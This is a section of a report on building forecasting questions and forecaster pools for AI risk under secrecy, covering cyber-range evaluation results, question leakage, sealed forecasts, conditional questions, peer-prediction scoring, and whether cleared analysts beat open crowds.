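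### How quickly thresholds date

In April 2026 a sensible question writer might have set a much lower bar. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. It warned that test networks without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and began building harder ones.

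Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. A security firm helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. OpenAI's models beat it the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

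| Range | What it simulates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Later version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened network, no planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
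| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figures for the later version of Mythos come from a news item, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The median time and cost of a successful run also fell quickly, from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These results are strong evidence about hardened networks but weaker evidence about defended ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasizes that the models found routes nobody had planted for them. But the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The November test would not count under the question above because it had no live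 defenders. A panel would also have to read the logs to see which runs used the error.

GPT-6 Astra's results were less dramatic on FrontierCyber, a test that sets challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 30% of the "Medium" challenges, 39% of the "Hard" ones and none of the "Elite" ones. The higher score on "Hard" than on "Medium" suggests that human difficulty labels are a poor guide to what a model will find difficult, which makes it harder to set a threshold one level above today's performance.

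In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that pace too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A question writer who set a threshold at four times the current task length would have expected it to last 16 months on the first estimate and about nine on the second. Leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, but cyber ranges in 2026 lasted only months.

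The best remedy is probably to ask the same question at several levels of difficulty. The first level might be a hardened network, the next a network with automatic monitoring, then one with live defenders, and finally a real company that has agreed to let testers attack it. If models clear two levels in a season, the others remain useful. Asking at several levels also exposes incoherent forecasts, since nobody should give models a better chance at a harder level than at an easier one when the other terms are identical.

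### What the wording gives away

A precise forecasting question can reveal a secret before anyone answers it. In December 2026, Filippo Valsorda guessed at a hidden code-breaking discovery from the list of cryptographic methods that the NSA told operators to remove. A question such as "Will anyone break the P-256 curve without a quantum computer before March?" would give readers a similar clue.

The more surprising a question is, the more it leaks. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a government knows of a weakness in P-256, and that its forecasters would ask this question 60% of the time if they knew of one and 5% of the time if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is 12, so seeing the question raises the outsiders' odds from 1:9 to 12:9, a 57% chance. If the same question had appeared in every quarterly batch for three years, alongside others on RSA, AES and a dozen more methods,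 they would learn almost nothing from it.

A team should write its sensitive questions before it needs them and ask them on a fixed schedule. Somebody who doesn't know the secret can draft the wording from a template. A ladder of thresholds at every ten points also helps, because a single threshold of 73% on some test suggests that officials will act at 73%. The extra questions take up forecasters' time, and they can alarm people if they leak. Investors sold bitcoin in December on very little information, and a leaked list of encryption questions could easily have the same effect.

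Sometimes no wording is safe, and the team needs a proxy question, which asks about something observable that would be evidence about the secret. Instead of asking about P-256, the team might ask whether the NSA will bring forward its deadline for replacing elliptic curves. A proxy is worth asking only if its answer depends on the hidden fact. Officials might bring the deadline forward because they are worried about quantum computers, so a yes would be weaker evidence of an AI discovery than it seems. They could also leave the deadline unchanged to avoid revealing the discovery.

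### Rulings that rest on secret tests

Suppose the network question goes to a cleared pool (the small group of forecasters allowed to see the relevant secrets) and the test takes place on a classified range. A panel with access to that range then has to decide how the question resolves. The panel should include people who neither built the range nor supplied the model, and no member should know what anyone forecast.

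Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) faced much the same problem in the trial they report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They mixed the samples from both groups of participants before assessing them, so the assessors couldn't tell whose work they were judging. They also found that one of their thresholds was too strict for the equipment they had provided, and they lowered it after the study ended but before they learned which group each participant belonged to. Forecasting panels will sometimes have to repair a bad question too, and they can do it fairly as long as they don't know who will gain from the change.

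Suppose in May 2027 a model takes control of the network in six runs out of ten. The panel reads the logs and finds that one run relied on a password a technician had left behind by mistake. That leaves five successful runs, so the answer is yes, and a forecaster who said 60% receives a Brier score of 0.16.

Telling forecasters their scores can reveal the ruling. Anyone who said 60% and sees a score of 0.16 knows that the model succeeded, which may be a secret from a compartment they don't belong to. The panel can instead report an average over twenty or more questions. An average protects the individual answers fairly well, though forecasters will learn more slowly from their mistakes.

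The forecasts also need protection from tampering. If the record is secret, an official could change an embarrassing forecast afterwards and few people would be able to object. A cryptographic hash guards against this by using a formula to turn any file into a short string of characters (64 for the common SHA-256 method). Anyone with the file can compute the string, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a different file that produces the same string.

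To seal a forecast, the forecaster writes down the question, its rules, the probability and a long random number, hashes them together, and gives the hash to someone outside the team, such as an inspector general. When the question closes, the forecaster opens the original file, and anyone with the right clearance can check that it produces the same hash. Without the random number, someone who knew the question and its rules could hash them with each of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

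Someone could still seal ten different forecasts and later open only the best one, so the register should accept one current entry per person per question and keep a record of every replacement. It also makes sense to keep a paper copy in a safe. The companies have not named the algorithms affected by the 2026 discoveries, and a forecast about code-breaking should not depend entirely on cryptography that may itself be broken.

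### Warnings that prevent what they predict

On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a warning that told organisations to reassess their defences. If they act on it and a wave of attacks never comes, a forecaster who predicted the wave will get a bad score, even if the forecast helped prevent the attacks.

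One way to avoid this problem is to ask about the capability separately from the harm. Patching company networks doesn't make a model any worse at attacking Zero Energy. This approach works less well when people respond by holding back the models or the research. If the NSA did ask companies to pause their work on cryptography, as unnamed sources told several outlets, a forecast that models would break some cipher by January might turn out wrong because officials believed it and asked for the pause.

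The more direct remedy is to make the question conditional on no intervention, such as "If the government places no new limits on AI models, will there be an attack of this kind by 2028?" If the government does intervene, the question is void and nobody receives a score. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions for a related reason: officials learn little from a bare "20%" about whether their own actions would change the probability.

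However, accurate forecasts on these questions can mislead readers about a policy's effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments were more likely to impose mandates when deaths were high, so a forecaster could correctly expect more deaths in places with a mandate while believing that mandates save lives. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* discusses the same objection to conditional prediction markets. With AI, the same bias would make inaction look safer than it is.

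Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Without government intervention, the chance of a major attack is 40% if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. The government will intervene 80% of the time if progress is fast and 20% of the time if it is slow. Most cases without intervention are therefore cases of slow progress, and the chance of an attack among them is only 12%. But if officials committed today to doing nothing whatever happened, the chance would be 22.5%. A minister who took the 12% as the risk of inaction would underestimate that risk by almost half.

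Karger and colleagues address this by asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays as it is. For the network attacks, forecasters would assume that the government commits today to imposing no new limits. This removes the clue about how fast progress turned out to be, but if the government later imposes limits, nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

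### When test scores and real help part

A cyber range is a fairly close proxy for a real attack. In biology the usual proxy is a written test, which is less like the real task. By 2025 leading models were beating experts on tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether these models would help a beginner in the laboratory.

In a trial in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety classifiers off. On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%),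 compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The models may still have helped. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though not significantly on any of them, and they tended to get further through the steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

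Suppose forecasters using such a trial as a proxy thought it equally likely that the models doubled the odds and that they did nothing. The chance of a "not significant" result was 64% if the models doubled the odds and about 95% if they did nothing. From that result alone, forecasters should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 40%, a small change for an eight-week experiment. A question on a trial like this should therefore allow a ruling of "inconclusive", or ask about the size of the effect and its margin of error.

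The result is still evidence against inferring danger directly from a test score. In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters (people selected for their record of unusually accurate forecasts) had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so they overestimated both how often beginners would succeed and how much AI would help them. But the models tested date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case, so it would be a mistake to take it as reassurance about the much stronger models of December 2026. It would be better to repeat the trial with newer models, and to pair every question about a biology test with one about what people can do in a laboratory.

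### Scoring against other people's forecasts

The panel cannot rule on some questions, for example because it has no access to a foreign laboratory or because a government intervened and made the original forecast impossible to check. Two families of methods are meant to reward careful, honest answers to these questions by comparing people's answers with one another.

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which divides skilled forecasters into two groups. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and closer guesses earn larger rewards. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to look for the truth too. But everyone can also end up giving a lazy answer because they expect everyone else to. Karger and colleagues argue that a few participants known for their diligence can prevent this.

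A randomised experiment tested the idea on questions that did have answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann 2024), a review of more than 25 such methods, puts the number of participants at 1,284. Participants rewarded for predicting other forecasters were about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a third that had no incentive to be accurate. That is encouraging, but Lehmann points out that the participants were predicting a separate panel of superforecasters, whom they may have trusted as a stand-in for the truth. Two groups of equals might behave differently. In a second study, two teams of superforecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their answers were similar but could not be checked.

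Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecast, so someone who has read a secret memo and believes 90% should still answer 30% if the other group hasn't seen the memo and will say 30%. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other side has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. With five people it would be 59%, and if the information is in a compartment that none of them can enter, it is 100%. Reciprocal scoring can therefore work within one compartment, among people who have all read the same file, but across compartments it would reward people for ignoring facts that only they were cleared to see.

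The Bayesian truth serum takes another route. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for an answer and for a guess at how everyone else will answer. It then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The score for an answer is

log(share of people who gave it ÷ geometric mean of the shares people predicted).

Suppose 30% of a group of analysts say that a foreign laboratory already has some capability, while the typical prediction was that 20% would. Each analyst who said yes scores log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41 using natural logarithms. The other 70% say no, and if the typical prediction for that answer was 78%, they each score about −0.11. This favours honesty because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes the laboratory has the capability tends to expect a higher share of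 yes answers than the rest of the group does, so to that person the honest answer looks like the one that will prove more common than the group predicted.

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested the truth serum on 133 people by asking which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. People who stood to earn $25 for a high truth-serum score claimed to know fewer of the invented items, even when the experimenters also paid them ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise. But the experimenters had told them that honesty would pay. Lehmann argues that experiments like this mainly show the effect of that announcement, which he calls the "intimidation method". A version in which Weaver and Prelec explained nothing is better evidence for the formula, because people still became more truthful as they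 saw their scores.

The same pair of questions can also be used to pick an answer. MIT News reports that choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across several kinds of question. IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, funded work at MIT that applied the truth serum to political forecasts. It would be hard to use with a pool of cleared forecasters, though. The original method needs a large group and works with categories such as yes and no, so it can't directly score a forecast of 35%. Lehmann thinks the evidence is too thin to recommend any of these methods for use in policy yet. In one experiment he describes, which tested a related method, players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people paid a flat fee were more honest.

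Neither method can detect an error that everyone shares. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on a rival scheme, notes that results like the truth serum's assume people's beliefs come from independent random events. Analysts who have all read the same intelligence report don't meet that assumption. Suppose two cleared groups rely on a report that a foreign laboratory lacks the chips it needs, and both put its chance of success at 10%. One dissenter doubts the source and says 60%. Reciprocal scoring, which uses the squared gap from the other group's forecast, gives the 10% forecasters a perfect 0 and the dissenter 0.25. If the laboratory then succeeds, scoring against the outcome gives the majority 0.81 and the dissenter 0.16. Something similar could have happened with Zero Energy, where two panels of well-informed testers might have agreed closely that it would last into 2027.

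An easier safeguard is to check only a few answers thoroughly. Lehmann notes that under a rule such as the Brier score, forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe, even when there is only a chance that anyone will check. A panel that can make only six thorough rulings a year could collect forecasts on 30 questions, then draw six by lot. Hong and colleagues assigned people to groups using random numbers that NIST publishes, at times they had named in advance, so that nobody could rig the draw. The same method would work here. Forecasters would have to take all 30 questions seriously, and the rulings might reveal an error they shared.

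### How long a record takes

Checking only a few answers makes it much harder to learn who is good at this. Suppose a government wants to know whether one group of forecasters is better than another, and the true difference is 0.02 in Brier score. On any one question luck matters more than skill, and the difference between the groups varies with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√n. For 0.02 to equal two standard errors,

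0.02 = 2 × 0.15/√n, so √n = 15 and n = 225.

At 30 settled questions a year, that takes seven and a half years. If the panel rules on only six a year, it takes more than 37 years.

Even this is optimistic. With 225 questions, a group that really is better by 0.02 has only an even chance of showing a lead of two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 450 questions, or 15 years, by which time many of the forecasters would have changed jobs and the models would be very different. The questions are also unlikely to be independent, because one surprisingly strong model can settle ten of them at once.

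A larger gap of 0.05, with the same variation, would take only 36 questions to detect, a little over a year's work. So a cleared programme can hope to find out fairly soon whether one group is much better than another, but it shouldn't use a year of scores to rank forecasters who are close together.

It should also stop forecasters from choosing which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 will worsen that score by answering any question whose true probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. The questions a government most needs help with are usually in that range. If forecasters can decline them, the best score may go to whoever avoided them most carefully. Requiring both groups to answer every question removes that advantage and makes each ruling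 count towards the comparison.

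## Choosing between a small cleared pool and a broad crowd

Once a government has written its questions, it has to decide who should answer them. It can ask a small cleared pool, whose members are allowed to see the relevant secrets, or a much larger open crowd that works only from public information. The pool knows more, but individual mistakes cancel out better in the crowd. A short formula gives the size of that benefit.

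### How far averaging helps

Duke University professor Jack Soll asks his classes how many dollars' worth of nickels would fit in a 1.5-litre bottle. The guesses run from $20 to $2,000, but they average $70 and the right answer is $69, according to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. Averaging works this well because the high guesses offset the low ones. It will usually help forecasters of AI capabilities less, because they read the same news and lack the same facts, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

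Suppose n people each forecast the month in which an AI model will first take over a defended test network. Three numbers describe their errors. The common bias, b, is how far off they are on average over many questions of this kind. The individual spread, s, is the standard deviation of one person's error around that bias. The correlation, r, measures how far their errors move together from one question to the next, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The expected squared error of the group's average is then

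b² + r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n.

Every forecaster's answer contains the same bias, so the average does too, which adds b² to its expected squared error. The rest of the error is the variance of the average, which is the sum of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs of forecasters, divided by n². The n pairs that match a forecaster with themselves contribute s² each, and the n(n − 1) pairs of different forecasters contribute r·s² each, so the variance is r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n.

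Recruiting more forecasters shrinks only the last term, towards zero, and leaves the shared error, b² + r·s², unchanged. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. With equal correlations and no bias, n forecasters are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand forecasters are worth about two independent ones.

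Professional economists show the same pattern. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) took forecasts from a quarterly American survey that began in 1968 and measured the accuracy of the average forecast for thousands of random groups of each size from one to 20. Groups of five to ten got most of the available benefit. Groups of 20 still had about 80% of a single forecaster's squared error on economic growth and about 60% on inflation. Diebold and colleagues link this difference to the growth forecasts being more alike than the inflation forecasts.

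### An example in months

The figures below are invented. The open crowd predicts a date six months too late on average, which could happen if it judged by released models while the companies' internal models were six months ahead. One cleared pool has seen results from those internal models. The other has read a secret file that turns out to be irrelevant, and its members have had similar careers, which makes their errors more correlated. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

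| Group | n | b | s | r | Shared error, b² + r·s² | Last term | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open crowd | 1,000 | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 108 | 0.07 | 10.4 months |
| Ten people from that crowd | 10 | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 108 | 7.2 | 10.7 months |
| Cleared pool, useful secrets | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.6 | 42.4 | 2.6 | 6.7 months |
| Cleared pool, irrelevant secrets | 10 | 6 | 12 | 0.7 | 136.8 | 4.3 | 11.9 months |

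Expanding the crowd from ten people to 1,000 reduces its typical error by only about a third of a month. A single person with the useful secrets would have a typical error of 8.2 months, which is smaller than that of the full crowd's combined forecast. But the pool with irrelevant secrets does worse than ten people picked at random from the crowd. Access to secrets is worthwhile only when it removes bias or some other part of the error that people share, because averaging over a large crowd already removes the unshared part at little cost.

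Secret information may have to remove most of the cleared pool's bias just for the pool to match the crowd. Suppose a secret file reduces only the bias and leaves the pool with a spread of 12 months and a correlation of 0.7. The bias would have to fall from 6 months to 1.7 before the ten cleared people matched the crowd.

This is hard to see from the forecasts themselves, because the disagreement within a group reflects only (1 − r)·s², the part that averaging removes. In the example, the standard deviation of the answers is about 8.5 months for the crowd and about 6.6 months for the pool with irrelevant secrets. The pool is less accurate, but its members agree more closely, so an official comparing the two groups might well trust the pool more. Soll and his colleagues found this tendency when they asked participants to imagine owning a retail company and to say how much they would rely on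 four consultants' predictions of its value. Participants who saw only the predictions put more trust in consultants who gave similar answers.

### Small crowds that beat large ones

The formula treats everyone in a group as equally good. Real forecasters differ, so a team can also gain by choosing them well.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, ranked people by past accuracy and averaged the answers of only the top few. In about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators, the whole panel's average had an error 21% smaller than the typical economist's. The economist who had done best in the previous round was only 15% better than typical, while groups of two to ten with the best recent records were on average 26% better. Three people were enough to beat the whole panel. In laboratory tasks, such as guessing temperatures and prices, it took seven people with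 good long-run records to beat the full group. Soll describes a similar result in a later account of the published research. The average forecast of the ten best economists over the previous five quarters became less accurate as he and his colleagues added more people.

Relying on a single top forecaster is risky. In a *Wall Street Journal* panel of about 50 economists, the most accurate forecaster in the second half of 2005 ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation in the next half-year. People still tend to choose a single expert. When Mannes and colleagues let students rely on either one economist or the average of all 11, the students chose one economist 80% of the time. An official who asks for "the one person who really knows" is making the same choice, and secrecy makes it more tempting because there may seem to be only one such person.

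Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a better way to choose forecasters than past accuracy alone. They calculated how much the crowd's score changed when they left each person out, which rewards people who are right when most others are wrong. They tested this on 420 volunteers who had each forecast at least ten of 104 current events. Keeping only those who improved the crowd's score, and giving more weight to those who improved it most, closed 28% of the gap between the plain average's score and a perfect one. Weighting everyone by their own past scores did worse than the plain average.

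In a second study, of professional forecasts of European inflation, the best group had six members, and groups of one or two did worse than the whole panel. On economic growth, the same professionals did no better than giving every outcome an equal chance, so there was hardly any skill to select. Only 27% improved the crowd's forecasts of both inflation and growth, while 41% improved only one. If skill carries over so poorly between two measures of the same economy, a team shouldn't assume that its best forecasters of hacking will also be its best on biological weapons.

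Good groups can be much larger than six. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri studied fantasy soccer, in which entrants score points when the real players they choose do well. Each week, entrants name one player as captain, and that player's points count double. Following the most popular choice among 61,635 entrants would have earned about 280 points from captains over the season, compared with 212 for copying one entrant at random. Thirty random entrants did about as well as the whole crowd. When the researchers used earlier seasons to predict the best entrants, groups of those entrants scored over 300 at every size up to 10,000, although scores varied erratically among the smallest groups.

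The ideal group size depends on how quickly skill declines from the best forecaster to the worst. In a simple model that Goldstein and colleagues built, the best person is right 80% of the time and each later person slightly less often, and a majority vote works best with 61 people. Unlike averaging, voting gets worse as the group grows if most people are wrong about a hard either-or question, because the wrong answer becomes more certain to win. In *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016), Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute and her colleagues found that groups of about five to seven are likely to do better than larger ones on such questions.

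The evidence closest to national security comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA ran for US intelligence from 2011 to 2015. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compares superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season, with crowds three times as large on 136 questions. In a prediction poll, 139 superforecasters had a 23% lower Brier score (lower is more accurate) than 430 other people. In a prediction market, 122 superforecasters had a 20% lower score than 404 others. Even two teams of superforecasters, 24 to 28 people in all, beat more than 300 others. The poll and the market were about equally accurate, so who took part mattered more than which system they used. Some of the superforecasters' advantage may come from workshops the organisers held for them. Teamwork alone can't explain it, because the other people in the poll also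 worked in teams, and everyone in the market traded alone.

The researchers formed their small groups by picking the best people from a much larger number, so these results don't support relying on a cleared pool that is small only because the law excludes everyone else. If a government has 200 suitable people with the right clearance, the top 2% is four people, and the compartment may admit only one of them.

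### What a clearance does to a pool

Clearance investigators judge whether someone can keep secrets, and nobody checks whether that person can forecast. The clearance process changes the pool of forecasters in several ways, most of which increase the error its members share.

One drawback of a cleared pool is that a Top Secret clearance can take most of a year. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks models can complete would grow nearly fourfold in nine months. Someone recruited for knowing the latest models may therefore know mainly about old ones by the time they start, unless they keep working with new ones while they wait.

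While candidates wait for clearance, a team can have them forecast public questions. Each season of the IARPA tournament lasted about nine months and settled between 85 and 147 questions, which is enough for a rough ranking. Atanasov and colleagues found that ordinary forecasters' rankings correlated from one season to the next at 0.38 in polls but only 0.20 in markets, so a poll is the better trial for most candidates. Even a poll's ranking is too rough to pick the best candidate, but the team can use it to drop the weakest.

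People with clearances are also busy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo, reports that earlier tournaments struggled to get leaders to give analysts a reason to take part, and that most attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence work failed because of internal politics. If only four of the ten people in the pool with useful secrets reply, the pool's typical error rises just from 6.7 months to 7.0, as long as those four are representative of the ten. The error rises more if the people who know most are too busy to answer.

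Similar careers do more harm, because ten analysts who trained in the same agency and read the same reports will tend to make the same mistakes. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed mathematically that the best person to add to a group may be a less skilled one whose errors differ from everyone else's. Suppose the pool with useful secrets can add an eleventh member. Another insider would leave its typical error at 6.7 months. A newcomer with a bias of 6 months and a spread of 12 months would be a much worse forecaster than the insider, but would lower the pool's error to 6.5 months if their errors had a correlation of only 0.1 with the other members' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, adding the newcomer would slightly increase the pool's error.

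*Optimal Forecasting Groups*, a mathematical study of how to mix types of forecaster, concludes that the most accurate type should form the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors are least correlated should dominate in a large one. For a pool of ten, that probably means eight or nine people with the best records and one or two who think quite differently.

People who would bring a different perspective are often hard to clear. The United States generally gives clearances only to its citizens, which excludes many of the researchers who build American models. Someone who has worked in a Chinese laboratory would be especially useful for a question about Chinese models, but an investigator would probably look hardest at that person's foreign contacts. British testers have run some of the most informative cyber evaluations, but a British clearance doesn't by itself give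 anyone access to an American compartment.

Company experts are easier to admit to a cleared pool if they are citizens, but they have a stake in the forecasts, because predicting that their employer's or a rival's next model will be dangerous could delay its release. Government staff have interests too, since an alarming forecast may bring their agency money or authority. If everyone comes from one employer, their biases add up. Choosing people from rival companies and from agencies that compete for the same budget lets some of the biases cancel, which is better than trying to find experts with no interests.

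Forecasters may also give a fact too much weight because it is secret. Mannes and colleagues note that people often mistake having more information for having more expertise, and access to a secret file is a visible sign of having more information. Suppose the public evidence points to a 30% chance that a model will pass some test, and a secret report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the right answer is 39%. An analyst impressed by the report's markings treats the ratio as 4 and says 63%. This raises the analyst's expected Brier score by 0.058 compared with answering 39%. Ignoring the report and staying at 30% would have raised it by 0.008, about a seventh as much. Everyone in the compartment has read the same report, so if they all overrate it, averaging their answers won't correct the error.

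### Which group should answer which question

The team should choose separately for each question, because a secret that nearly settles one may be irrelevant to the next. It can start by asking someone who has read the file, but won't be forecasting, how far it would move a sensible outsider's answer. In the example where the file corrected only the bias, the cleared pool became the better choice once the file moved the answer more than four months in the right direction. The figures in that example are invented, so a team should replace them with its own, taken from similar questions that have already been settled.

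If the secret information would hardly change the forecast, the team should ask outsiders, preferably a few dozen with good forecasting records. One such question is when a company will release a model that passes some public test. Cleared people could answer this too, but their time is better spent elsewhere.

If the answer depends mostly on secret information, the cleared pool should make the forecast. For example, even a large crowd of outsiders can't work out from public information whether an unreleased model has already broken a particular cipher. The pool should have at least three members, and five or six if that many people can be given access, because the studies found groups of one or two unreliable.

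Many questions need both groups because secret facts are only part of the answer. To forecast when criminals will use AI to take over company networks, it helps to know what internal models can do today, which is secret. It also helps to know how quickly criminals adopt new tools and how slowly companies patch their systems, which plenty of outsiders understand better than a cleared analyst does. Using both groups also makes sense when the secret information might be wrong, because the outsiders haven't read it and can't be misled by it. Each group should record its forecast before seeing the other's. If the forecasts are far apart, someone with access should find out whether a secret fact explains the gap before anyone combines them.

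The choice of who answers a question, like its wording, can reveal where the secrets are. The team should therefore also give the cleared pool some randomly chosen questions on which the government has no secrets. The scores on those questions will also show how well the pool's members forecast without special information.

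## Checking whether access to secrets improves forecasts

The cleanest test of whether secrets improve forecasts would be to ask two similar groups the same questions, let only one read the secret files, and score both. None of the best-known studies did this. They scored cleared analysts alone, against each other, or against volunteers who differed from them in several ways.

It is hard to check whether access to secrets improves forecasts, partly because US intelligence agencies do not systematically assess the accuracy of their estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser point this out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, and note that many scholars and officials defend the practice by saying that such assessment would be impossible or unwise. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman write in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that, in their experience,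 many people in the agencies resist measurement and prefer to have colleagues review an analysis critically. Reviewers can catch a bad argument this way, but they can't learn whether the events that analysts call likely tend to happen.

### Canadian analysts who were accurate but too cautious

Canada has the best published record. In 2014, Alan Barnes and David Mandel, a researcher at Canada's defence research agency, scored a large set of forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reports that the forecasts explained 76% of the variance in what happened, and calls this much better than earlier research had found.

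That percentage comes from splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = V − D + C.

V is the variance of the outcomes, which is x(1 − x) if a share x of the events happened. D measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. C, the calibration index, is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. "Explained 76%" means that D was 76% of V. The analysts' calibration index was 0.016, so if half the events happened, V would be 0.25 and their Brier score would be 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.016, or about 0.076. The better of the two invented forecasters in the earlier calibration example scored 0.07 on easier questions, but explained only 56% of V.

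In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts. They could score the 2,013 that used phrases they could translate into numbers, such as "likely". Accuracy was again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident. An underconfident analyst can tell which events are coming but understates their probability, for example by saying 75% about events that happen 90% of the time. An official who takes the 75% literally will prepare too little.

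Accountability may explain why analysts are both accurate and cautious. Analysts whose managers will hold them to their words have a reason to work carefully, and also to hedge. Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence in forecasts that mattered more for policy. Yet *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* reports that analysts' training warns them about overconfidence and almost ignores underconfidence. It argues that such warnings will mainly make analysts hedge more.

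The Canadian results show that people with access to secrets can forecast well, but not that the secrets were the reason, because nobody without access answered the same questions. Some of the questions may also have been easy, since they came from statements the analysts had chosen to make. An American study of unclassified analysis reports found a calibration index of 0.018, almost the same as the Canadian figure, which is weak evidence that good calibration didn't require secrets.

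### A prediction market on a classified network

In 2010, the office of the US Director of National Intelligence and IARPA launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on a classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market received about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Several hundred of them took part regularly. Participants traded in points because money could have created conflicts of interest. For example, an analyst advising the president on how to prevent a coup could have stood to earn $5,000 if it happened.

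A market limited to people with clearances may have too few traders. On a question about an obscure border dispute, an analyst who wanted to buy might wait days for a seller. The classified market therefore used an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade and adjusts its price after each purchase or sale. Under the logarithmic rule it followed, a trader who moves the price from p to q gains

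b × ln(q/p) if the event happens, and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't,

where b sets how many points are at stake and a negative gain is a loss. Suppose b is 100, the price is 30%, and an analyst reads a cable that convinces her the true chance is 60%. If she moves the price to 60%, she gains 69 points if the event happens and loses 56 if it doesn't. By her own estimate she should expect to gain about 19 points, and stopping at any other price would earn her less.

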